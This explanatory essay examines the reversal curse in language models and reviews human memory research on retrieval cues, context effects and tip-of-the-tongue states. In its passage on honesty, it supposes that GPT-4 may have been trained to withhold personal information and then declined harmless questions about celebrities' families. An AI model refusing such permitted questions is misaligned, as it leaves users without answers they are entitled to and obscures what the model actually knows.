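# Retrieval Failure or Divided Belief: Cue-Dependent Memory and Context-Dependent Answers in Language Models

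## Why the same model answers one question and fails its equivalent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state an enormous number of facts without looking anything up, but whether they state a particular fact can depend on which part of it the question supplies. The standard example concerns the actor Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, correctly answered "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but failed to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) brought this example to wide attention. Over a list of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

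The title of their paper has become the name of a broader finding. Models that have learned "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question, which gives B and asks for A. The direct question gives A and asks for B. Writers presumably mention Cruise's mother mostly when writing about Cruise, so the direct question asks for his mother and the reverse question asks for her son.

Reversing a fact requires swapping the names and inverting the relation. If only the names are swapped, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes false. The correct reversal is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the fact presented in training as A R B and the reverse task as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the relation that holds from B to A whenever R holds from A to B. If a fact does not support such an inverse,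 a model that does not reverse it has made no mistake.

GPT-4 failed the Pfeiffer question in more than one way. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) quotes it apologizing and saying it does not have the information, while *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports an invented answer. Newer models often get this famous question right, as Zero To Mastery's *Exercise* on the reversal curse points out, probably because their training text includes pages written after the example became famous. There is still a gap between direct and reverse questions for less famous facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. The questions covered facts that the model could reproduce in their original setting, and thinking (the intermediate text that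 a model produces before its final answer) was switched off.

### How a fact gets into a model

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "wasn't" is very unlikely. To write text, the system picks a likely word, adds it to the end, and predicts again from the longer string. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next word is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin". The unit it predicts is actually a token, which may be a whole word or only a piece of one.

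A neural network makes the predictions. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum on. These numbers, called weights, make up nearly all of what training can change. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

A language model trains on text that people have written, predicting each token of a passage in turn. After each prediction, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. For example, when the model reaches "is" in the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the procedure makes "Mary" a little more likely after those words. After training on many passages that mention the fact, the model will complete the sentence reliably. The fact is stored as a change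 spread over the weights, not as an entry in a table that an engineer could read, and that change is only guaranteed to affect the prediction that the procedure corrected. The sentence never requires the model to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because his name comes first.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, produces a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it on sample instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people have ranked. This later training affects how readily a model admits ignorance. In one ranked pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the rejected response is simply an admission of not knowing what malaria is.

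The prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes what the model predicts from but not its weights. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, "When the conversation ends, whatever was learned has vanished". Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without the answer appearing in the prompt. The puzzle in the opening pair concerns only parametric knowledge. Berglund and colleagues point out that if a user pastes in the sentence about Cruise's mother and then asks for Pfeiffer's son, GPT-4 has no difficulty. So the model doesn't fail because it can't grasp that a man's mother has that man for a son.

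### What "belief" has to mean

One candidate explanation involves a model's beliefs, so the word needs a definition that can apply to a machine. Here, a belief is a state that guides answers and actions across situations. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven will give that time to a friend who asks, leave the party at half past ten, and refuse to bet that trains run until midnight. Positing a belief is useful because a single state explains all three behaviors.

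Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this idea precise. They represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. An observer estimates the number from some of the model's responses and then tries to use it to predict the others, which may be probabilities the model states, bets it accepts or decisions it recommends. It is useful to describe the model as having a belief when one number can predict these responses, and not otherwise. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar notion of belief, which covers both what a model states and which action it picks when given a choice of software tools.

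Whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Anyone who accepts this will probably also doubt that models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest attribution of mental states to models, comparing it to the way people credit animals with beliefs without supposing that a dog's belief is just like a person's. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the positions in between. They report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set for an internal state to count as belief-like: it should track the truth, cohere with the model's other such states, be detectable by the same method in different subject areas, and be used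 by the model in producing its output.

We can choose among the three explanations without settling any of this. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief", which allows that kind of neutrality. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the supposition that it has the belief, whatever else may be true of it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that such terms apply too easily, since ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed, would "quasi-desire" to know more about them. The objection has some force against a definition based on one kind of behaviour, but less against one that requires a state to guide behaviour across situations, because ELIZA's supposed desire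 would guide nothing beyond its stock questions.

A harder problem is how many situations the state has to cover. Millière and Buckner describe the worry that models' answers vary too much between prompts for us to credit them with stable beliefs. If a belief had to guide every relevant answer, GPT-4 would have no belief about Cruise's mother just because it failed the reverse question. The definition would settle the matter before anyone looked at the evidence. People would do badly by that standard too. It is more sensible to require that a belief guide a range of answers and actions without fixing how wide that range must be, because the three explanations differ in large part over how wide it is in a given model.

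### Three accounts of the failure

According to the retrieval account, the model's weights contain the fact, but the failing question doesn't bring it out. Calderon and colleagues argue that this explains most factual errors in the strongest models. If so, a model that has just failed one question in the opening pair should be able to answer "Tom Cruise" when given a better retrieval cue, such as a hint, a list of candidate names or a chance to think before answering, with no change to its weights.

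On the missing-entry account, training stored the fact in one direction only, so the weights link Cruise to his mother's name but don't link her name to him. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) argues for this account and attributes the failure to the order of words in training text. If the account is right, rewording the question about Pfeiffer's son should fail, unless the new wording helps the model guess Cruise some other way and check the guess against the fact it has stored. Further training on sentences that put the mother first should fix the problem.

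The divided-belief account holds that the system has separate bodies of belief, or fragments, that guide its answers in different contexts. Philosophers developed this idea to explain people who act on a fact in one setting and overlook it in another. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) gives some background for applying it to models, which can build parallel internal versions of the same content when they encounter it in, say, both English and Swahili. In the opening pair, the fragment that guides answers about a film star would include the fact about his mother, while the one used when the question begins with an unfamiliar woman's name would lack it. The model should then also leave Cruise out of other tasks in the second context, such as listing Pfeiffer's relatives or sending her children an invitation.

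The retrieval and divided-belief accounts both allow that the information is somewhere in the system, but they differ over what is happening when the model fails a question. On the retrieval account, the model has one stock of information and has not reached a particular item in it. On the divided-belief account, a different stock is guiding the answer, and that stock may be internally consistent. One account need not cover every fact. A model may hold one fact that it cannot reach and lack another altogether, and GPT-4's apology would read the same in either case.

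### What depends on the answer

Anyone who measures what a model knows has to assume, at least tacitly, some explanation for its wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). We can't tell from a wrong reply whether the model lacks the fact or has it and can't retrieve it. A score on reverse questions understates what the weights contain if the retrieval account is right, but is accurate for that direction if the entry is missing. If belief is divided, we can't say whether the model knows who Pfeiffer's son is without specifying the context.

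The remedies also differ. Developers need more or better pretraining text, or a larger model, to supply facts that a model lacks. When the model has the facts but can't retrieve them, Calderon and colleagues argue that developers would do better to work on the later stages of training, and buying a larger model to fix the problem could waste a lot of money.

These accounts also affect whether a model's denial counts as dishonest. Smolin and Wilder observe that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so accusing a model of deception assumes that it has beliefs and that an evaluator can find out what they are. MASK, a test for lying in language models that they cite, rests on this assumption. Suppose an evaluator gets "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from the direct question, then asks the reverse one and receives the apology about not having the information. Comparing the two replies would make the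 apology look like a lie. On the missing-entry account, the apology is nearly true, since the model has nothing that leads from her name to his. On the retrieval account, it is false, because the weights do contain the information, but it may still be innocent, as when a person denies knowing a name that they remember an hour later. If belief is divided, the apology fits the fragment that produced it and conflicts with another. On any of these accounts, the apology is not a lie in the ordinary sense, which would require the fact to have been guiding the model when it denied having it.

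That last possibility is real, because developers do train models to withhold some information. Berglund and colleagues raise it about their own example, suggesting that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals and that the habit may have spread to harmless questions about celebrities' families. Such training cannot be the whole explanation, since they found the same lopsided pattern in Meta's Llama-1 models, which did not have it. For any single refusal, though, an evaluator has to consider trained reluctance alongside the three accounts, and cannot tell which is responsible from the wording of the refusal.

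## How recall in people depends on cues and context

The retrieval account takes its main idea from the study of human memory. People often fail to recall something they know, then recall it when given a hint. Everyday experience is a poor guide to how often this happens, because we seldom know what a person has stored. Experimenters therefore teach everyone the same material in the same way and vary only the retrieval cues at test. A retrieval cue is anything present when someone tries to remember that helps bring the memory to mind, such as a question, a hint, a place or even the language of the conversation.

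### Words that come back with a hint

The standard demonstration comes from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in and around Toronto and analysed the answers of 929 of them. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped under category names, with one, two or four words to a category. One list, for example, had cow and rat under four-footed animals. The students knew that they had to remember the words but not the category names. When the list ended, half of each class got a page of numbered blank lines. The other half got a page that listed the category names, with blank lines for the words in each. The students did not know beforehand which page they would get.

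Students given the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although the difference for the shortest list with the largest categories was small enough to be chance. The names helped more with longer lists and fewer words per category. They helped most with 48 words from 48 categories, where students given the names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16.

Both groups had heard the same recording after the same instructions, so on average they had stored the same things. The uncued students must therefore have had in memory many of the words they failed to recall. Tulving and Pearlstone described such words as available but not accessible, terms that psychologists still use. A memory is available if it is in storage, and accessible if the present cues bring it out. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that we can't infer what people have in memory from what they recall.

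Some of the gain from category names could come from guessing. A student who sees "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering it from the list. To estimate this effect, Tulving and Pearlstone used published norms, which record the words people most often come up with for a category. On the list with the smallest reliable gain, which had 24 words in six categories, cued students wrote down an average of 3.1 more words than uncued students. Guessing alone should have added only about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7, roughly ten times as much.

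The cues worked by bringing back whole categories. When students recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not they had been given its name. Without the cue, a student might forget that the list had contained weapons at all, but one who remembered a weapon recalled as many others, on average, as a cued student did. Tulving and Pearlstone took this to mean that recall has two separate steps, reaching a group of memories and then reaching the items inside it, and that category names help only with the first.

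Everyone then took a second test, this time with the category names. The students who had taken the first test without the names now recalled more words from every list but one, though they had not heard the lists again. They never quite caught up with the students who had the names from the start. Access can also vary when the test conditions stay the same. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and then recalled it three times in a row. Only about half of the words came up all three times.

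Even with all 48 category names as cues, students still missed about 13 of the 48 words. Some of those words may have been gone from memory, and others may have needed a better cue. A blank line on an answer sheet looks the same in either case, although someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state at least feels sure of knowing the word.

### When a strong cue fails

According to the hypothesis of associative continuity, the best cue for a word is another word that people strongly associate with it. For example, "white" makes most people think of "black", unlike "train", so "white" should help someone remember that "black" was on a list, however they studied the list.

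The rival principle is encoding specificity. Encoding is the process by which a person turns an experience into a memory, and the principle holds that a cue works to the extent that the person stored it together with the thing to be remembered. Tulving and his colleague Osler had proposed a stricter version in 1968, in which a cue works if, and only if, the person stored its relation to the item at the same time as the item itself. Under that version, a cue the person did not store with the item gives no help, however closely the two are associated elsewhere.

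Donald Thomson, then Tulving's student, set out to prove this wrong. Thomson (1984) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he came to Toronto to study social psychology but was assigned to memory research under Tulving. He avoided Tulving for three months while running experiments that he expected to reveal Tulving's foolishness. The results supported Tulving, and the two men published them together.

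In Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, students studied lists of 24 target words in capital letters. Each target had a weak cue and a strong cue. For BLACK these were "train" and "white", and for STEAK they were "knife" and "meat". In published norms, the strong cues made 42% of people think of the target, on average, and the weak ones 1%. Some students saw each target alone, some saw it next to its weak cue, and some next to its strong cue. At the test they got no cues, the weak ones or the strong ones, whether or not they had seen those cues before. The first experiment gave these averages, out of 24 words:

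| Cue during study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

The results for weak cues fit encoding specificity, since the cues helped students who had studied with them and hindered everyone else. The results for strong cues are harder to reconcile with it, because those cues raised recall from 14.1 to 19.0 among students who had studied the targets alone. Thomson and Tulving could reply that a student who sees BLACK alone will probably think of "white" anyway, and so store the two together.

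The two theories differ on students who study BLACK with the cue "train" and then get the cue "white" at the test. If encoding specificity holds strictly, "white" should not help, and the score should stay at 10.7, the same as with no cue. If associative continuity holds, the score should be 19.0. It was 13.9, which neither theory predicted. Thomson and Tulving suggested that some students had ignored the weak cues and stored the words as if they had seen them alone.

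The principle risks becoming circular. If a cue works, we conclude that the person must have stored it with the word, and if it fails, we conclude that they didn't. Without other evidence of what the person stored, no result could count against the principle. Fowler (2011), in *Discrimination Problems in Context-Dependent Memory*, describes a distinction between the nominal cue, which the experimenter presents, and the functional cue, which is everything that shapes the memory. This makes the problem worse, because an experimenter controls only the nominal cue. According to Thomson, his colleagues at first fiercely disputed the results and the theory, but later insisted that both were obvious.

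Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what people store and predicting the result beforehand, as Thomson and Tulving tried to do. In a second experiment, some students first worked through two lists with the weak cues present both at study and at test, so that they learned to pay attention to the cues. They recalled 18.3 words per list. They then studied a later list with weak cues but were unexpectedly tested with strong ones. Recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 of students who got no cues at all. The same strong cues had raised recall from 11 words to more than 16 in other students, who had studied without cues.

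The sudden switch may have confused people, so a third experiment mixed both kinds of cue in one list and marked the new cues on the answer sheet. Students recalled 73% of the words they had studied with a weak cue if they got that cue back, and 33% if they got the strong one instead. Thomson and Tulving regarded 33% as about what people recall without cues, but this experiment had no uncued test, so they were comparing it with their earlier ones. They also admitted that they could not explain why students recalled only 3% of the words when a weak cue replaced the strong one they had studied. The gap between 33% and 3% fits associative continuity better than their own principle.

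Later work has challenged the "only if". In at least two studies, strong cues did help people who had studied with weak ones. One of these found that strong cues beat weak ones whatever people had studied with, although recall was still better when the cue stayed the same than when it changed. In *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match* (Lu and Goh, 2009), students recalled 32% of words when given the weak cue they had studied, 25% with a strong cue they had not studied, and 9% with an unstudied weak one. Each kind of cue had its own set of words, so part of the difference may come from the words themselves. Even so, strong cues helped without having been studied, so the evidence fits the graded form of encoding specificity but not the strict form.

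A person may leave an answer blank because the word didn't come to mind, or because it did and they rejected it or were unwilling to risk it. Higham (2002) reanalysed this kind of experiment to separate these possibilities, comparing tests where people could leave a blank with tests where they had to write something. *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory* (2005) is a reply to Higham, and its title states its conclusion.

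Encoding specificity alone does little to explain the reverse question. A person who stores Pfeiffer's name together with Cruise's has stored each with the other, and the principle gives no reason why one should be a better cue than the other. Thomson and Tulving always printed the cue to the left of the target and tested in that direction, so their experiments do not show whether people given BLACK would have recalled "train".

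### Recalling a word after failing to recognize it

Many psychologists in the 1960s thought that people recall a word in two stages, first generating candidates and then recognizing the right one. If so, people should never be able to recall a word that they can't recognize. A recognition test should also measure what is in memory better than a recall test does, since people are given the word and only have to judge whether it was on the list.

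An early result counted against this view. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had gone through the whole list twice without a mistake. He then showed them the second word of each pair and asked whether they had learned it. They failed to recognize about 10% of these words, though they had just recalled all of them correctly when given the first word of each pair.

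Tulving and Thomson (1973) showed a larger version of this effect in experiments that Fowler reviews. People studied weakly related pairs, such as "whisky" with WATER. Next they saw a strong cue that had not been on the list, such as "lake", and wrote down the words it made them think of, which often included "water". They were then asked to mark any of those words that came from the study list. Finally, they saw "whisky" again and tried to recall its partner. In the first experiment, people recognized only 24% of the list words they had written down, but they recalled 63% of all the list words in the final test. The two percentages have different bases, since the first leaves out words that people never wrote down, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

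Tulving and Thomson explained it by encoding specificity. People had stored water as something you add to whisky, and "water" as a response to "lake" did not lead back to that memory. In their words, "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective", and a copy of the word itself is only another cue, which may be a bad one.

Santa and Lamwers (1974) argued that the people in the experiment were confused about the task. Others pointed out that a higher total for recall doesn't show that people recalled the same words they had failed to recognize. Wiseman and Tulving (1975) answered both objections. They got a similar pattern after making sure that people understood the task, and they put the probability of a word being recalled but not recognized at 36% in a given list. A year later they got the effect with cue words unrelated to the targets.

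Recognition failure doesn't always appear, though. In another experiment from the same debate, people studied words with weak cues, then either thought of the targets themselves or picked them out on a test the experimenter had made, and recall was no better than recognition. Tulving noted that recognition tests usually give higher scores than recall, so recognition failure is an exception that experimenters can produce by arranging the cues carefully. It still shows that people can see the right answer and not recognize it as something they learned.

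### Why a closer match can make recall worse

Psychologists often stretch encoding specificity into the broader claim that the more closely the test resembles the original experience, the better people remember. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, call this the encoding-retrieval match and point out that the original principle requires some overlap between cue and memory but doesn't imply that more overlap is better. Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argued that the broader claim confuses correlation with cause. A closer match usually comes with better recall, but only because it usually also makes it easier to tell the right memory from the wrong ones.

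A simple rule makes his point precise. Let X be the cue, E₁ the memory that the person wants, and E₂ to Eₙ the other memories that might come up instead. Let s(X, E) be a number for how well the cue matches a memory. The chance of retrieving E₁ is then

P(E₁) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

The chance of retrieving the target is its match to the cue divided by the sum of all the candidates' matches, including the target's.

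Suppose that a cue matches the target at 0.4 and a single rival at 0.1. The chance of retrieving the target is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If adding a detail to the cue raises both matches to 0.6, the chance falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.5. The person is now less likely to remember the target, even though the cue resembles it more, because the target's match rose by half while the rival's rose sixfold. A richer cue helps only if it raises the target's match by a larger proportion than it raises the combined match of the rivals.

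Psychologists call a cue overloaded when it fits too many memories. Poirier and colleagues cite an experiment by Craik and Tulving in which one, four or eight words shared a cue, and people did worse the more words shared it. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names likewise helped most when each name stood for a single word.

Lu and Goh tested Nairne's idea directly. Forty students studied lists of ten unrelated pairs, such as "abort" with DONKEY, and were then tested with either "abort" alone or "abort" together with "a four-footed animal". When DONKEY was the only animal on the list, the extra cue raised recall from 24% to 37%. When every target on the list was an animal, recall was 28% with or without the extra cue. In both cases the extra cue brought the test closer to what the students had studied, but it helped only when it narrowed down the answer.

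A closer match had no effect in that experiment, but Poirier and colleagues showed that it can hurt performance. They taught people to link each of a few targets with a set of cues, some unique to one target and others shared by two. People practised until they made few mistakes, so that the experimenters could measure how quickly they identified the target. Adding a shared cue to the test increased its match with the learning phase but could make people slower, because the shared cue also pointed to another target. The effect in people who knew the material this well was slower identification, which doesn't imply that they would have forgotten anything.

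Under the rule, the chances of retrieving each candidate add up to one, so a person always retrieves something. The rule describes how someone comes up with the wrong name, but to explain why nothing comes to mind, we would have to add a threshold, a minimum match below which a memory can't be retrieved.

By this rule, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" should be an excellent cue for recalling that she is Tom Cruise's mother, because a model has presumably stored very little with her name, while "Tom Cruise" is linked to hundreds of facts about his films, marriages and interviews. Yet the reverse question, which asks who her son is, fails. If models followed the rule, competition from other facts would be an unlikely reason for this failure. The match between her name and the stored fact would have to be very weak or absent.

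### Places as cues

Encoding specificity also gives reason to expect that people will remember something better in the place where they learned it, if they store details of the place along with it. In the most famous test (Godden and Baddeley, 1975), divers listened to lists of words either on land or about seven metres down in cold water. Four minutes later they wrote down what they remembered, in the same environment or the other one, and each diver did all four combinations. They recalled many more words when the environments matched. In a second experiment, divers who learned on land, spent the interval in the water and returned to land for the test did about as well as divers who had stayed on land throughout, so the disruption of moving did not cause the difference.

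Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, calculates that the effect of surroundings on memory in that experiment had a Cohen's d of at least 2.7. Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of the spread between scores, and psychologists normally call 0.8 large. Smith and Vela (2001) pooled the experiments on surroundings and memory and found a reliable but typically much smaller effect, with a d of around 0.25.

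The effect of context also depends on the kind of test. Godden and Baddeley (1980) found no effect of environment when divers only had to recognize the words. That makes sense if cues compete for influence, because a recognition test supplies the word itself, which is a far more specific cue than being underwater. Later researchers have found effects on recognition in some circumstances. Mood follows a similar pattern. Fowler reports a review by Eich (1995) in which a change of mood between learning and test affected free recall more than recognition, and only when the moods were intense and very different.

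Murre repeated the divers' experiment with sixteen divers in Amsterdam and found that they did no better when they learned and recalled in the same environment. They remembered more of what they had learned on land, wherever they were tested, and they recalled words learned underwater better on land than underwater, the opposite of the original result. His main analysis treated the 64 scores as coming from 64 separate people, which loses some of the advantage of testing each diver four times, but a paired comparison also found no benefit from matching environments.

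Murre's experiment differed from the original in several ways. He used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, ran all four conditions in about an hour and a half instead of four days, and had a television crew filming throughout. He used sixteen divers because an effect as large as the original would almost certainly show up with that many. If the true effect is closer to 0.25, a rough calculation suggests that sixteen divers would detect it only about 15% of the time. His result is therefore good evidence against an effect as big as the one in the textbooks, but weak evidence against a small one. FORRT's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Murre's as the only replication of the original.

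A virtual-reality experiment from 2021 had more success. Sixty-four people explored either an ocean floor, where they bent down to open chests, or the surface of Mars, where they reached up to floating rocks. In each chest or rock they found the name of an object and judged whether it would be useful for living there. They then took a surprise memory test. Those tested in the same world recalled 32% of the 48 words, and those tested in the other world recalled 26%. Only the words judged useful showed a reliable benefit. This suggests that being in the same place helps people recall an item only if they have connected the item with that place. An earlier virtual-reality study that only showed words against changing backgrounds found no effect. The 2021 experiment combined too many features to show which of them made the difference.

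The ratio rule may explain why places are such weak cues. Every word a diver learned underwater shares the water as a cue, so being underwater again can help separate that list from others but can't pick out one word within it. Fowler studied this by varying how many word pairs shared the same background picture or typeface. He concluded that whether bringing back the context helps depends heavily on how many memories share it.

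What counts as the same context is also unclear. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert argue in *Contextual inference in learning and memory* (2023) that the brain has to infer its context from clues that include the surroundings, the results of its actions and the passage of time. Readers find it harder to recall a story's events in order across a phrase like "A while later" than within a single scene, even though their own surroundings have not changed. Murre's divers may not have experienced a warm swimming pool as a different context. But this explanation brings back the circularity problem, because anyone can say after a failed experiment that the contexts were not different enough.

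The effect of context is more dramatic in animals. Heald and colleagues describe experiments in which a rat learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock, then stops fearing it after hearing the tone without shocks in a different chamber. When the rat goes back to the first chamber, it fears the tone again. The second round of training apparently left the first memory intact and added another, with the chamber determining which one guided the rat's behaviour. Philosophers have used context effects as evidence that belief is divided into fragments, and this one seems to fit that view.

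The evidence for these effects varies in strength. Hints about the content of a memory greatly improve recall, and Tulving and Pearlstone's check makes it hard to attribute the gains they found to guessing. Poirier and colleagues call cue overload well documented and reliable, and a cue that people studied with a word generally helps them recall it more than a comparable cue they didn't study. The claim that unstudied cues never help has not held up, and recognition failure depends on careful arrangement of the cues. The effect of place is probably real, but it is small enough that an experiment with sixteen people could easily miss it or, by chance, greatly exaggerate it.

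## Tip-of-the-tongue states and one-way recall in people

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't recall a word but is certain that they know it and are about to remember it. Diary studies cited by Ball (2025), in *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval*, suggest that people have one at least every week, and more often as they age or when they are under stress. These states are a close human parallel to the retrieval account, because the person often turns out to have had the word in memory. The failure also runs in one direction, since someone who can't recall "sextant" from a description of a navigational instrument may recognize the word immediately on hearing it.

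### What people know about a word they can't produce

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, began by watching for these states in themselves. One of them, trying to remember the name of a relative's street, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord. The street was Cornish. All four names start with "Co" and have two syllables, stressed on the first. But a few matches like this could be coincidence, and in several months of observing themselves and asking friends, they found fewer than a dozen good cases.

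They then induced the states by reading definitions of 49 rare words, such as "nepotism", "ambergris" and "sampan", to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates. Students who knew the word, or didn't know it at all, waited. Those who felt on the verge of recalling it guessed its first letter and number of syllables. They also listed any other words that came to mind, noting whether each resembled the missing word in sound or in meaning. The experimenter then read the word aloud, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been trying to recall.

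The students reported 360 of these states, and in 233 of them Brown and McNeill could establish which word the student had been seeking. The students guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time, and its number of syllables equally often. Nobody knows exactly how well pure guessing would do, so Brown and McNeill used the words that students had listed as similar only in meaning as a baseline. These shared the missing word's first letter in 8% of cases, while the words listed as similar in sound shared it in 49%. The similar-sounding word also had its main stress on the same syllable as the missing word in 37 of 49 usable cases, but Brown and McNeill were not sure of this result because some students and words contributed several cases.

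Some students may have only imagined that the word they heard was the one they had wanted, so Brown and McNeill looked at 36 cases in which students recalled the word before anyone read it out. These students had guessed the first letter correctly 56% of the time, compared with 42% for students who recognized the word only when they heard it. People who were closer to recalling a word therefore knew more about it.

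Ball reports that Huebert and colleagues (2023) compared people in tip-of-the-tongue states with people who had failed to recall a word without being in one. The first group offered more guesses about how the word sounded, but their guesses were no more accurate, apart from a slight advantage on first letters that may come from a tendency to guess common ones. Brown and McNeill's experiment is good evidence that people can know parts of a word they can't produce. But it had no such comparison group, so it doesn't show that people know more about a word when they have the tip-of-the-tongue feeling than when they don't.

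### Why the word doesn't come

In many theories of speech, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then retrieves its sound. Koriat and Nussinson, in *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, place the tip-of-the-tongue state between these steps, where the speaker has chosen a word but its link to the sound has failed or is too weak. They cite a study by Caramazza and Miozzo in which Italian speakers could correctly guess the grammatical gender of a word they couldn't say. Since a noun's gender is mostly arbitrary, the speakers had apparently found the particular word and not just its meaning.

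Brown and McNeill considered two accounts of the stored memory. In one, the entry for "sextant" is incomplete and contains little more than two syllables, an initial S and a final T. In the other, the middle letters are there but too faint to read. A person with an incomplete entry should accept an invented word such as "sekrant" as the missing word, since it fits everything they have, while a person with a faint entry should reject it. Brown and McNeill never ran this test, but students sometimes recalled the word without help, which is impossible if the letters aren't stored. Brown and McNeill therefore favoured the faint entry, and suggested that similar-sounding words such as "secant" and "sextet" bring out the letters they share with "sextant".

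Another explanation is that words like "secant" get in the way of the right word. Koriat and Nussinson describe how a definition activates many candidates that fit it only roughly. These interfere with recall, but they also strengthen the feeling that the right word is about to arrive. Some researchers think that a person has to suppress a compelling wrong candidate before they can recall the right one. People in these states do produce similar-sounding words, but this alone doesn't show whether the words help or hinder recall.

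Neither explanation accounts for the feeling of certainty, which can arise when there is nothing to retrieve. Ball describes an experiment by Schwartz (1998) in which people reported tip-of-the-tongue states about unanswerable questions, such as the currency of a country that doesn't exist. Metcalfe and colleagues (1993) taught people word pairs and found that the states became more common when the cue word was more familiar, but not when its link to the missing word was stronger. This suggests that people infer that they know the word from whatever clues they have, including how familiar the question seems. The inference may even be conscious. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, Calabi (2016) imagines someone trying to name the author of *Huckleberry Finn* who remembers that the name starts with T and rhymes with "rain", and concludes that they must know it because they would not otherwise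 have these clues.

Schwartz and Metcalfe proposed in 2011 that we separate the failure to retrieve a word from the judgement that it is in memory. Both kinds of explanation can then be right. A weak link or a rival word would explain why retrieval fails, and inference would explain why the person feels that they know the word.

People in this state often find the word without being told it, as students did in 95 of Brown and McNeill's 233 cases. Searching for a word also seems to make it easier to retrieve later. Yaniv and Meyer (1987), as described by Koriat and Nussinson, found that words people had failed to retrieve stayed more accessible than other words for up to half an hour, particularly when the feeling of knowing had been strong. Finding the word may help more than being told it. Ball cites experiments in which people were more likely to get stuck on the same word again if they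 had not resolved the state themselves the first time, apparently because they had learned the unsuccessful search.

### How far to trust the feeling of knowing

People can feel that they know an answer without feeling that they are about to recall it. Psychologists call this broader judgement the feeling of knowing. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced a test of it that later researchers have used in dozens of experiments. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each one they miss, they predict whether they would recognize the right answer, and then they take a multiple-choice test on the missed questions. Hart tested groups of 22 and 16 people and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what they had stored in memory.

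Later work supports a more modest verdict. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, call the accuracy typically found "reliably above chance but far from perfect". In their own experiment, 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21, then ranked the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answers. On a four-option test, the correlation between ranking and success was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When a student recognized one answer and missed another, they had ranked the recognized one higher roughly 65% of the time. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because students can pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others.

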